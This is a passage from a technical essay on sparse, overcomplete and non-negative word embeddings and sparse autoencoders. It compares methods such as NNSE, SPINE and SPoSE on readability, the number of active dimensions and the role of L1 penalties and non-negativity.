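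A second experiment, by Lewicki and Sejnowski, is limited evidence for using many dimensions because the two dictionaries it compared both had 128 directions. The learned dictionary coded 64-sample stretches of speech at 2.19 bits per sample, against 3.86 for a standard Fourier dictionary. The saving therefore came from learning the directions, not from having more of them.

Faruqui and colleagues cite this tradition when they describe sparse, overcomplete codes as a way to increase separability and interpretability. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) lists the advantages of overcomplete codes as robustness to noise, greater sparsity and a more flexible match to the structure of the data, none of which guarantees that a person can interpret the codes.

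Superposition gives a more direct reason to lengthen a finished vector. A network that has more concepts to represent than dimensions can give each concept its own direction and add up the directions of whichever concepts are present. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision model. The model's vector for a picture of an elephant plus its vector for a picture of a pink ball comes close to its vector for a picture of both. Suppose there are N concepts, of which at most K are present at once. The theory of compressed sensing then implies that the original concepts are recoverable, with high probability, from a vector whose length M is greater than some constant times

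K log(N/K).

Ignoring the constant and using natural logarithms, 50 themes out of a million require a vector of about 495 dimensions, and 50 out of 16 million require about 634. A vector of ordinary length can therefore hold far more themes than it has dimensions, provided few of them are present at a time. The code must then be longer than the vector to give each theme its own dimension. The result assumes that the vector is a weighted sum of sparse themes and that the dictionary is already known, but in practice an algorithm has to learn the dictionary. The formula also can't be used to choose the code's length, because it doesn't give the number of themes.

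### One vector, infinitely many codes

An overcomplete dictionary has a drawback that a shorter one need not have: the same vector has infinitely many exact codes. Take an invented case in which the vector for "orchard" is (1, 1) and the dictionary has three directions: fruit at (1, 0), trees at (0, 1), and fruit trees halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). Each of these codes rebuilds the vector perfectly:

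| Code for "orchard" | Fruit | Trees | Fruit trees | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate themes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| One with negative weights | −0.41 | −0.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.34 |

The general reason is short. If a dictionary D has more directions than the input has dimensions, then some set of weights *n*, not all zero, makes the directions cancel out, so that nD = 0. For any code *a* and any number *t*,

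(a + tn)D = aD + t(nD) = aD.

In the example, *n* is (−0.71, −0.71, 1). A dictionary with 3,000 directions for 300-dimension vectors has at least 2,700 independent sets of weights like *n*. Unlike in the case of rotation, the axes here are fixed, but a vector's code is still not uniquely determined. Banning negative weights narrows the choice, but in the example the weight on "fruit trees" can still be anything from 0 to 1.41.

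The method therefore needs another rule to pick one code. Lewicki and Sejnowski express this rule as a prior, an assumption about which weights are probable before seeing the data. With a Gaussian prior, the method picks the code with the smallest sum of squared weights, which in the example uses all three directions. With a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, it picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights, as the L1 penalty does. This code uses only some of the directions and sets the weights on the others to zero. The vector for "orchard" is compatible with both fruit and trees as separate themes and the single theme of fruit trees, so the choice between them depends on the rule.

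Under the L1 rule, an exact code never needs more active dimensions than there are numbers in the input, however long the code is. A 3,000-dimension code for a 300-dimension vector can always be at least 90% zeros, and a 30,000-dimension code at least 99%. A higher percentage of zeros in a longer code therefore doesn't show that its vectors are easier to read.

### What happened when researchers changed the length

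Murphy and colleagues compared embeddings with different numbers of dimensions on five tests of word meaning: two on sorting nouns into categories, two on similarity judgements and one on picking synonyms. SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions and got worse on some of the tests beyond that. NNSE did much worse than SVD when both had few dimensions, but it kept improving as dimensions were added and needed at least 1,000 to do well. The two methods' best results were similar. Murphy and colleagues attribute NNSE's need for more dimensions to the fact that SVD puts more information into each dimension, whereas NNSE has to cover the whole vocabulary with only a few dimensions active for each word.

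They also used the vectors to predict brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 everyday objects. NNSE again improved as the vectors got longer, but this time SVD didn't get worse. The prediction method weights each dimension separately, so it can reduce the effect of noisy ones, which cosine similarity can't do. SVD's best length therefore depends partly on the test.

NNSE was most readable at 300 dimensions. Murphy and colleagues gave people the word intrusion test on up to 300 dimensions of each model. People found the odd word in 36 of 50 dimensions (72%) for the 50-dimension NNSE model, 277 of 300 (92%) for the 300-dimension model, and 257 of a sample of 300 (86%) for the 1,000-dimension model. The coverage argument predicts the rise from 50 to 300 but not the fall at 1,000, which means that the model that did best on the tests of word meaning was not the most readable. Having more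 dimensions doesn't explain readability on its own either, since SVD scored 44%, 46% and 28% at the same three lengths.

For SPOWV, Faruqui and colleagues recoded 300-dimension GloVe vectors at 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 times their original length. The average score on their tasks rose steadily up to 10 times, or 3,000 dimensions, and then began to fall. This is the cleanest evidence that overcompleteness itself is useful, because the method and the input stayed the same while the code grew longer than the input. But the tasks were word similarity and classification, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the longer codes were also more readable.

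SPINE's results point to a trade-off between readability and performance on practical tasks. Subramanian and colleagues found that the dimensions were less coherent and less readable when there were 500 of them instead of 1,000. With 2,000 or more, the dimensions were more readable than with 1,000, but the vectors did much worse on practical tasks. They give no scores for these other lengths, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Their result also conflicts with NNSE's, where readability peaked below 1,000 dimensions. The two methods had different inputs, training objectives and vocabularies, so there is little reason to expect one best length for both.

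### One dimension for every word

Subramanian and colleagues note that once there are as many dimensions as words, each word can have its own dimension. Its embedding is then a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that dimension and 0 everywhere else. They consider such vectors highly interpretable but expect them to do significantly worse on practical tasks.

One-hot vectors don't encode similarity between words. The dot product of any two different words is zero, so "pear" is as far from "melon" as it is from "lawyer", and a program that learns something about pears can't apply it to melons. One-hot vectors are also interpretable only in a limited sense. A person knows exactly what the "pear" dimension stands for, but the dimension has no theme to recognise, because only one word has a non-zero value on it. Nobody could build a word intrusion question for it, since the question needs four or five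 top words that belong together.

NNSE's objective allows each word to have its own dimension. Suppose the dictionary contains every word's own direction, scaled to length 1. Each word can then be represented exactly by its own direction alone, with a weight equal to the length of its vector. This code is as sparse as possible, but it doesn't group any words. No other exact code has a smaller L1 penalty, because a weighted sum of length-1 directions can't be longer than the sum of the weights. Limiting the number of dimensions makes words share them. There must be enough dimensions to cover the vocabulary, but few enough that words share themes. Within that range, larger dictionaries divide broad themes into narrower ones.

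### People's similarity judgements need only tens

The best counter-example to the coverage argument is a psychology study, *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which built a sparse, non-negative embedding of 1,854 objects without using any text. Zheng and colleagues showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 1.45 million judgements, covering about 0.14% of the possible triplets. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the version that Hebart and colleagues published in 2020, describes sampling so few triplets as a gamble that the mental space has far fewer than 1,854 dimensions.

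Their method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), gives each object *i* a vector xᵢ of non-negative values. The similarity of two objects is the dot product Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ, and choosing an odd one out amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The probability that people pair *i* with *j* when the third object is *k* is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

If a beetle and a bison have a similarity of 2, and an abacus has a similarity of 0 to both, the model predicts that people will pair the animals 79% of the time. Training adjusts the vectors to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with an L1 penalty on the size of the vectors.

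Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions. Many shrank almost to nothing, leaving 49, 14 of which describe a typical object. They are easy to recognise, with one for animals and others for metal, wood and the colour red. The 49 dimensions predicted 63.7% of new judgements. Guessing would get a third right, and no model could exceed about 67.3% because people disagree with one another. NNSE vectors got 49.1% with 2,500 dimensions and 39.7% with 50, though on a much smaller set of triplets. More dimensions helped NNSE, but on this task 49 dimensions fitted to people's choices did far better than 2,500 fitted to text.

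With more data, about 4.7 million judgements, the count rose only to 66. *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that these 66 dimensions can predict single judgements almost as well as people's own inconsistency allows. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) then put the odd-one-out question to AI models. They collected 4.7 million answers about the same 1,854 objects and again obtained 66 readable dimensions. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which works from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images.

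SPoSE's narrower domain explains part of the gap. Photographs of concrete objects leave out verbs, abstract nouns, place names and most technical terms. NNSE has dimensions for *inhibitors, antagonists, receptors* and for *pundits, forecasters, proponents*, neither of which could appear in SPoSE. But the number of dimensions doesn't shrink in proportion to the domain. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used the same kind of judgement on an even narrower subject, 600 photographs of 200 materials, and found 36 dimensions.

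The task probably matters at least as much. People can separate a beetle and a bison from an abacus without using anything they know specifically about beetles. Fine distinctions affect the answer mainly when all three objects belong to the same category, which is rare in random triplets. If a category contains 5% of the objects, all three will come from it about once in 8,000 triplets, or about 180 times in 1.45 million. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people know much more about each object than the task requires, and suggest collecting more triplets to capture differences within categories.

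Lists of object properties also support this explanation. Researchers asked people to list the properties of everyday things, and gathered 2,526 properties for 541 objects in one project and 5,929 for 638 in another. Many of these properties apply to very few objects. Zheng and colleagues found that their 49 dimensions predict such properties well, but they tested only the 100 most widely shared ones, each of which applied to at least 23 of 413 objects. This left out the rare properties, for which a long code should matter most.

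SPoSE's L1 penalty also tends to keep the number of dimensions low. Suppose two dimensions are nearly identical, and two similar objects each have a value of 1 on both. Together the dimensions add 2 to the objects' similarity (1 × 1 + 1 × 1). A single merged dimension with a value of 1.41 for each object adds about the same amount, but its L1 penalty is 1.41 per object instead of 2. The method therefore merges similar dimensions unless the data strongly support keeping them apart. Zheng and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, since a few merged dimensions may be easier to interpret than many near-duplicates. Merging may also explain some of the labels that *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists for its 66 dimensions. Many are plain, such as "textile", "red" and "tubular". Others, such as "wood-related or brown", "paper-related or flat" and "music-related,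 hearing-related, or hobby-related", look like the sharing that the coverage argument predicts for a short vector.

Even 66 dimensions may not be the full set. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, measured how much the 66-dimension embedding varies along each of its principal components. The variation declines smoothly, following a power law, all the way to the 66th component, whereas it should drop sharply at some point if people used only a small fixed set of dimensions. They expect the pattern to continue well beyond 66 if researchers relax the sparsity and non-negativity constraints, but they have not yet shown this. In brain scans of three people looking at photographs of objects, they found reliable signals along roughly 1,000 dimensions.

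## Why only a few dimensions are active for each word

A code with a thousand dimensions is readable only if few of them are active for each word. Sparsity is supposed to provide this, but the term can mean either that each word has few active dimensions, which makes its description short, or that each dimension is active for few words, which makes its theme narrow.

### Short descriptions and narrow themes

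Two invented codes for the same four words show that either property can hold without the other:

| Word | Code A, dimensions 1 to 4 | Code B, dimensions 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| pear | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| melon | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| lawyer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| attorney | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

In code A, no word has more than two active dimensions, but dimension 1 is active for every word, so it can't separate fruit from lawyers. In code B, no dimension is active for more than two words, but a reader has to interpret all four dimensions to understand "pear". Both codes have 9 zeros among their 16 entries, so the usual measure of sparsity, the percentage of zeros, is 56% for each and doesn't distinguish them.

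The two averages, however, always move together. Counting the active entries word by word gives the same total as counting them dimension by dimension, so with V words and K dimensions

V × (average active dimensions per word) = K × (average active words per dimension).

If V and K stay the same, halving the average number of active dimensions per word also halves the average number of words per dimension. Codes A and B differ in how evenly their active entries are spread, which these averages don't show.

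### How an L1 penalty picks out axes

The reconstruction error is the same for readable axes and rotated ones, but the L1 penalty is lower for the readable axes. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 penalty of 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41. A squared penalty would be 1 in both cases. For the four words that illustrated rotation earlier, the total L1 penalty is 14 on the fruit and law axes and 19.8 on the rotated axes.

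A word whose vector has length 1 and lies exactly halfway between fruit and law has the opposite L1 penalties, 1.41 on the original axes and 1 on the rotated ones. The total penalty is therefore smallest when the axes are the directions along which most of the data lie. If most words involved many themes at once, the L1 penalty would do little to distinguish one set of axes from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise requires that examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time.

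The penalty also settles which of several overlapping directions a word uses. NNSE's rule for a single direction, which subtracts λ/2 from the match and replaces negative results with zero, is called soft thresholding. With several directions, a solver can apply it to one direction at a time, using whatever part of the input the others have not yet explained. Suppose the input is (1, 0), λ is 0.2, and the dictionary has a fruit direction at (1, 0) and a dessert direction at (0.8, 0.6):

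1. The fruit direction's match with the input is 1, so its weight is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
2. Subtracting 0.9 times the fruit direction leaves (0.1, 0) unexplained.
3. The dessert direction's match with this remainder is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. This is below 0.1, so its weight is zero.

Further rounds change nothing, and the final code is (0.9, 0). On its own, the dessert direction would have had a weight of 0.7. Soft thresholding sets that weight to zero because the fruit direction already accounts for nearly everything the dessert direction could contribute.

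### Shrinkage and badly spread zeros

The solver gives fruit a weight of 0.9, although a weight of 1 would rebuild the input perfectly. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, so small weights lose a larger share of their value. A weight of 0.2 would lose half. For the small language model Pythia 70M, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured shrinkage of up to about 25% in codes with about 22 active dimensions. The penalty had to be large because weaker ones failed to suppress correlated features.

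Shrinkage harms a word's description more than a dimension's theme. Subtracting the same amount from every word's value on a dimension keeps the top words in the same order, but it distorts the proportions between a word's strong and weak dimensions and removes weak ones that may be real.

The L1 penalty also doesn't control how the zeros are spread across dimensions, and Subramanian and colleagues report badly spread zeros in their experiments. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. In its preliminary runs with an L1 penalty, the same small set of dimensions was active for every example, which left much of the code unused, as in code A.

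The reconstruction error partly counteracts this, since a dimension with the same value for every word doesn't help tell words apart. Besides spreading the zeros, SPINE improves on L1 through its partial sparsity loss, which is unrelated to how evenly dimensions are used. This loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

### What TopK changes

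TopK avoids shrinkage and lets a designer set the number of active dimensions directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires finding the λ that gives the desired number. But TopK doesn't control how evenly the dimensions are used. In the Pythia experiments, it left nearly 14% of dimensions dead, while the method proposed in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* left about 1%.

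Because *k* is a direct choice, researchers can vary it and watch what happens to the dimensions. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, did this for whole sentences. They trained a network to compress image captions into 500 numbers, then recoded these vectors into 2,000 dimensions with at most *k* active. To score a dimension, they took its ten highest-ranked captions and had a program measure how similar the captions were in meaning. Higher scores, meaning less negative ones, are better:

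| Vectors | Average coherence of a dimension's top ten captions |
|---|---|
| Random pairs of captions, for comparison | −3.12 |
| Dense, 500 dimensions | −3.00 |
| Sparse, *k* = 100 | −3.08 |
| Sparse, *k* = 50 | −3.03 |
| Sparse, *k* = 20 | −2.88 |
| Sparse, *k* = 15 | −2.86 |

With 100 active dimensions, the codes were at least 95% zeros but still less coherent than the dense vectors. They became more coherent than the dense vectors only at 20 active dimensions and below. On a second collection of texts, made up of film dialogue, this method never quite matched the dense vectors, though a version that enforced *k* during training did better than them at 20 and 15.

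Short codes also lost detail. With 15 active dimensions, the version trained with the limit turned "two cars parked on the sidewalk" into two buses parked on the curb. A dimension's top ten captions can also share a clear theme while most of the captions that activate it have little to do with one another. When Trifonov and colleagues scored ten captions drawn at random from all those that activated a dimension, the result at *k* = 15 was −3.06, close to the score for unrelated captions.

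A fixed *k* also rules out longer descriptions for the items that need them. Trifonov and colleagues tried Sparsemax, a function that lets the number of active dimensions vary, but the resulting dimensions scored worse than random pairs on the captions. In *SoftSAE* (2026), the autoencoder learns how many dimensions to activate for each input. The number closely follows the complexity of the text or image, so simple inputs get shorter explanations.

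### Checking the published counts

Percentages of zeros can mislead even when they are correct, and one of the best-known figures is not. For NNSE, Murphy and colleagues printed the first three rows of this table. The last row follows from either of the first two:

| | 50 dimensions | 300 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active dimensions per word | 9.0 | 28.8 | 51.1 |
| Active words per dimension | 6,422.4 | 3,418.5 | 1,818.2 |
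| Zeros, as printed | 81.94% | 90.39% | 99.95% |
| Zeros, as the counts imply | 82% | 90.4% | 94.9% |

The printed figure of 99.95% zero entries in the longest version must be an error. It would mean that the average word had half an active dimension and the average dimension was active for about 18 words. The paper's counts of 51.1 active dimensions per word and 1,818.2 words per dimension agree with each other, and elsewhere in the paper Murphy and colleagues mention about 50 active features per word.

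The corrected table also shows that sparser embeddings aren't necessarily easier to read. As the number of dimensions increases from 50 to 1,000, the share of zeros rises from 82% to 94.9%, but the average word has more than five times as many active dimensions to read.

The figures for SPOWV are in similar tension, although they don't strictly contradict each other. Faruqui and colleagues report 98% zeros for one set of 500-dimension codes, or an average of 10 active dimensions per word. They also picture the codes of six words from this set and note that the animal words have 102 active dimensions in common. Each of those words must have at least 102 active dimensions, about ten times the average. A minority of words could have that many, but no more than about one in ten if the average is 10. Either the animal words are unusual or one of the figures is wrong. If the figures are right,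 the average is a poor estimate for the words that a reader is likely to look up.

### Cutting finished vectors down

The descriptions in later models can be much longer. Guillot and colleagues trained SPINE and SINr on two collections of English text and gave SPINE as many dimensions as SINr: 4,460 for the smaller collection and 8,454 for the larger. More than 90% of the entries were zero, but a vector could still have up to 2,411 active dimensions in one model and 552 in the other for the smaller collection, and up to 4,885 and 1,010 for the larger. SPINE's vectors were 95% zeros, which leaves an average of about 223 active dimensions for the smaller collection and 423 for the larger. No one could take in a description that long, and it far exceeds the target of ten or so features that Guillot and colleagues take from psychology.

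They therefore tested how much of each vector they could throw away. For every word, they kept only the strongest dimensions, varying the number kept from 250 down to 10, and set the rest to zero. They compared the resulting similarities between words with human ratings on three standard tests. As a control, they did the same to dense word2vec vectors, keeping the values furthest from zero.

All three models scored about as well as before even with only about 50 active dimensions per word. SINr improved slightly, perhaps because its weakest values are mostly noise. With 10, all three scored worse, word2vec by the most, though the remaining values still held much of the information about similarity. A limit of 50 per word also narrows the dimensions' themes, because with 58,687 words and 8,454 dimensions, the average dimension can be active for at most 347 words.

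The word2vec control shows that preserving similarity scores after a cut is not evidence that a model's dimensions are meaningful. Keeping only 50 of the 300 values in each word2vec vector preserves the similarities, because the largest values contribute most to a cosine. When both models were cut to 100 active dimensions per word, only SINr's vectors helped a reader. Word2vec's strongest dimension was the same for "insulin", "mint" and "oxygen", and its top words were *scalar*, *tablespoon*, *vesicular* and *dystrophy*. SINr's three strongest dimensions for "mint" were about cooking herbs, guitars (which sellers describe as being in mint condition) and coins.

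In a second test, Guillot and colleagues replaced every remaining value with 1. This lowered the scores of SPINE and SINr somewhat, so the weights do carry information. But these binary vectors did better when they kept only 100 or 50 dimensions instead of 250. A weak value hardly affects a weighted vector, but in a binary vector it counts as much as the strongest one, so removing it helps. Guillot and colleagues did not test whether people can interpret the shortened vectors and leave that to future work.

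### When training allows too few or too many

Allowing only a few active dimensions during training can change the dimensions' directions, while dropping active dimensions from a finished vector does not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that a sparse autoencoder with too few active dimensions mixes themes that tend to occur together.

Suppose 80% of passages about skiing also mention snow, the two themes have perpendicular directions, and the code can use only one dimension per passage. A pure skiing direction leaves a squared error of 1 when snow is present and 0 when it is absent, averaging 0.8. A direction made of two parts skiing and one part snow leaves an error of 0.2 in both cases. Training therefore favors the mixture, even though neither theme then has its own dimension.

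Using artificial data with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an autoencoder can mix features together if too few of its dimensions are allowed to be active. In one experiment, an average of 2 out of 5 features were active at a time. An autoencoder with an average of 2 active dimensions recovered all five feature directions. They then started another autoencoder with the correct directions but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active dimensions, and training moved it away from them. It mixed features that tended to occur together with positive weights, and features that tended to exclude each other with negative weights. They suggest that in a language model, a dimension for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

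A larger version had 50 features, with 11 active on average. With 11 active dimensions, the autoencoder again found the right directions. With 18, it mixed some features but still got many right, whereas with 5 it mixed features in every dimension. The reconstruction error at 5 was 2.73 for the trained autoencoder and 4.88 for one built from the true features, so choosing the autoencoder with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct one. Starting at 20 and reducing the number to 11 during training also found the right features, but starting at 2 and increasing it did not.

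Nobody knows the right number of active dimensions for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign. Directions that contain pieces of the same features overlap more, and in the artificial data the average overlap was lowest at the correct number. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 dimensions on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. As they lowered the number of active dimensions, the overlap began to rise sharply at around 200. Classifiers that used only a few dimensions to recognise properties of a text also worked best near that number. Many published autoencoders have fewer than 100 active dimensions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most are too sparse.

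The figure of 200 active dimensions is a rough guide. For one Gemma layer, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range, so the measure is better for ruling out very low numbers than for finding the best one. A single number may also not suit every dimension. At 750 active dimensions, some dimensions seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each dimension, worked better with many active dimensions than a variant of TopK that lacks separate thresholds.

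Two hundred active dimensions may keep the themes separate, but they give readers a description about twenty times as long as the target of ten. One compromise would be to train with many active dimensions and show readers only the strongest few. The results of Guillot and colleagues suggest that this would preserve much of the information about similarity. It is less clear how far the argument applies to the older word embeddings, because neither NNSE's fixed λ nor SPOWV's tuning for word similarity tests whether the codes have enough active dimensions to keep related themes separate.

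Having too many dimensions in total can cause a related problem. A reply under the blog post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes artificial tests in which the code had more dimensions than the data had true features. The autoencoder learned dimensions for combinations, such as "red triangle" alongside "red" and "triangle", or learned duplicates.

Later work suggests that the best number of active dimensions depends on the length of the code as well as on the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data with 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average. Some features are correlated, and some can occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The paper tests five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 dimensions each, and none recovered the features perfectly with any number of active dimensions between 15 and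 45. The best score for being active exactly when the matching feature was present was about 0.88 out of 1, while simple classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97. Most of the autoencoders did well with about 25 active dimensions, fewer than the 34 active features in the data, probably because a code of that length has no room for three quarters of the features.

Whether fewer active dimensions are better also depends on the measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), one score penalised dimensions for being active when their feature was absent. For four of five designs, this score worsened steadily as the number of active dimensions rose from 15 to 45. A second score, which allows such false alarms as long as a dimension still distinguishes presence from absence, rose slightly or stayed level. False alarms matter a great deal to someone reading a word's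 active dimensions, because each adds a theme that doesn't belong, but less to someone who only wants to know which themes a model can represent.

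## Why no negative values

Even when few dimensions are active, their values can be negative, so a word could have −0.4 of a theme. NNSE, SPINE and most sparse autoencoders rule this out. One argument for doing so is that storing negative facts is wasteful. The other is that non-negative embeddings are easier to interpret, because themes can only add up and a word's active dimensions should list what the word involves.

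### How themes cancel

Suppose that "pear" occurs near *ripe* and *juicy*, and "lawyer" occurs near *court* and *client*. Two directions can rebuild both words. Direction 1 has a 1 for all four contexts, and direction 2 has a 1 for the fruit contexts and a −1 for the legal ones. "Pear" needs half of each:

| | ripe | juicy | court | client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × direction 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
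| 0.5 × direction 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum, the row for "pear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Pear" has a positive weight on direction 1, even though that direction is half about law. Direction 2 then subtracts the legal contexts that direction 1 added. "Lawyer" has weights of 0.5 and −0.5, so its fruit contexts cancel in the same way. SVD always mixes signs like this when every entry in the table is positive. Its first direction then has entries of only one sign, and the others must have both positive and negative entries to be perpendicular to it.

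Now suppose that all weights and dictionary entries must be non-negative. The row for "pear" has a zero for *court*, and non-negative numbers add up to zero only if each is zero, so every direction that "pear" uses must also have a zero for *court*. With two directions, the only solution, apart from order and scale, is one direction for fruit, (1, 1, 0, 0), and one for law, (0, 0, 1, 1).

This argument needs both restrictions, but NNSE, SPINE and sparse autoencoders restrict only the weights. Adding a third direction, (−1, −1, 1, 1), to the two in the table gives "pear" the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) and "lawyer" the code (0.5, 0, 0.5). No weight is negative, yet the unwanted contexts still cancel. These methods discourage cancellation mainly through the sparsity penalty. With all directions scaled to length 1, the cancelling code for "pear" has an L1 penalty of 2, while a code that uses the fruit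 direction alone has a penalty of 1.41. Non-negative weights guarantee only that each dimension has a single end to interpret.

### Two ends or one

The SVD dimension on which "pear" scored highest had *action* and *government* at one end and *species* and *award* at the other. To interpret such a dimension, a reader has to name the list of words at each end and work out how the two lists are related. A non-negative dimension has only the top list, and in a sparse one nearly every other word has a value of zero.

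Dimensions with negative values can still make sense. In the blog post *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations* (2017), Berend imagines a dimension for cuteness. *Kitten* and *puppy* have high values, *mole* and *badger* have lower ones, and *rat* and *zombie* have very negative ones. Cuteness hardly applies to words such as *cement*, *wind* and *airplane*, so their value should be zero. Dense vectors rarely contain zeros, so in them *cement* would get a nonzero cuteness score.

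A sparse signed dimension can mark a word as cute, the opposite of cute, or neither. A non-negative cuteness dimension would give both *rat* and *cement* a zero. Adding a second dimension for repulsive things could distinguish them, but the code would still lose some information about similarity. If *kitten* is 1 and *rat* is −1 on a signed dimension, their dot product is −1. On two non-negative dimensions it is 0, the same as for *kitten* and *cement*. The dot product of two non-negative codes can never be negative, so it can't distinguish opposites from unrelated words.

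The cuteness example is hypothetical, and Berend's real dimensions are less tidy. He listed the five words closest to each of several directions and matched the directions with relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The direction for *amendment, decision, inquiry, obligation, petition* matched the context of law, and the one for *coal, oil, food, cotton, grain* matched things located in a house, which describes the list poorly. These lists cover only one end of each direction, so we can't tell from them whether the other end holds opposites. The word intrusion test that Faruqui and colleagues ran on signed SPOWV codes has the same limit if its questions use only the top words.

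### From faces to words

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires the data, the codes and the dictionary to be non-negative. Paatero and Tapper proposed it in 1994, and Lee and Seung made it widely known in 1999 with an experiment on 2,429 small photographs of faces. They used 49 directions, each of which can be displayed as an image. The NMF directions looked like mouths, noses and other facial parts. Principal component analysis of the same photographs produced distorted whole faces, which it combined by adding and subtracting. Vector quantisation, which allows each photograph only one direction, produced 49 typical faces.

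Lee and Seung also applied NMF to word counts from an encyclopedia, with 200 directions. NMF represented the article on the United States Constitution by combining a direction containing *supreme* and *court* with one containing *president* and *congress*. The word *lead* was prominent in two directions, one with *metal*, *copper* and *steel* and another with *person*, *rules* and *law*, so NMF had separated two of its senses.

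The version from which NNSE descends adds an explicit preference for zeros. Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), objected that features in ordinary sparse coding can "cancel each other out", contrary to the idea of building a whole from parts. His objective combines half the squared error with the same L1 penalty as NNSE's, but every direction must have length 1 and no negative entries. For a fixed dictionary, Hoyer finds the codes by repeatedly applying

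new Aᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (XDᵀ)ᵢⱼ / [(ADDᵀ)ᵢⱼ + λ].

The numerator measures how well direction j matches the input, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction, plus the penalty. If the reconstruction already contains too much of the direction, the fraction is below 1 and the weight shrinks. A positive weight times a non-negative fraction can't become negative, so the rule needs no separate step to enforce the constraint.

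Hoyer's test shows what the sparsity penalty adds. He made 3 × 3 pixel images by adding up ten features: six single bars, which fill one row or column, and four double bars, which fill two adjacent rows or columns. Non-negative sparse coding with ten directions recovered all ten features. NMF with six directions found only the single bars, and with ten it missed even some of the single bars.

A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six directions rebuild every image perfectly, and adding more does not improve NMF's reconstruction. Adding directions can, however, reduce the sparsity penalty. For a double bar of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the bar has its own direction, but 1.41 if it is made from two single bars with a weight of 0.71 each. The same choice arose for "orchard". An overcomplete dictionary of ten directions for nine pixels is useful here only because of the sparsity penalty.

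Non-negativity and sparsity still often go together. In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained image models to produce features that follow a bell curve, or a related curve, with all negative values replaced by zero. The position of the curve sets the share of zeros. A bell curve centred on zero makes half the values zero, and one centred 1.64 standard deviations below zero makes 95% of them zero. They tried this replacement on the features, the target curve, both or neither, and using it on both gave the best trade-off between sparsity and accuracy in sorting photographs into 100 categories. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 95% of the values were zero. Banning negative values is therefore a simple way to get exact zeros, though the experiment didn't test whether people could interpret the features.

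### When positive parts are the right parts

Non-negativity also limits which factorisations can replace AD, since (AM)(M⁻¹D) is allowed in NMF only if AM and M⁻¹D are both non-negative. In the earlier example, rotating the fruit and law axes by 45 degrees gave "lawyer" a value of −2.83, which rules out that rotation. Reordering or rescaling the dimensions is always allowed and is harmless. Whether any other change is allowed depends on the data.

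The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild two words whose counts in two contexts are (2, 1) and (1, 2). So can the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), and many pairs in between. Non-negative amounts of two directions add up to exactly the points in the wedge between them, so the wedge must contain all the data. It must also stay within the region where both counts are non-negative. If the data also include words at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the wedge must fill that whole region, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only possible directions.

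Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, prove a version of this for any number of dimensions, where the wedge becomes a cone. Only one cone is possible if, roughly, some of the data is spread across the faces of the non-negative region, where at least one value is zero. Their examples are artificial images of objects with movable parts. These images meet the conditions if each part has some pixels of its own and the collection includes every combination of the parts' positions. NMF then identifies the correct parts.

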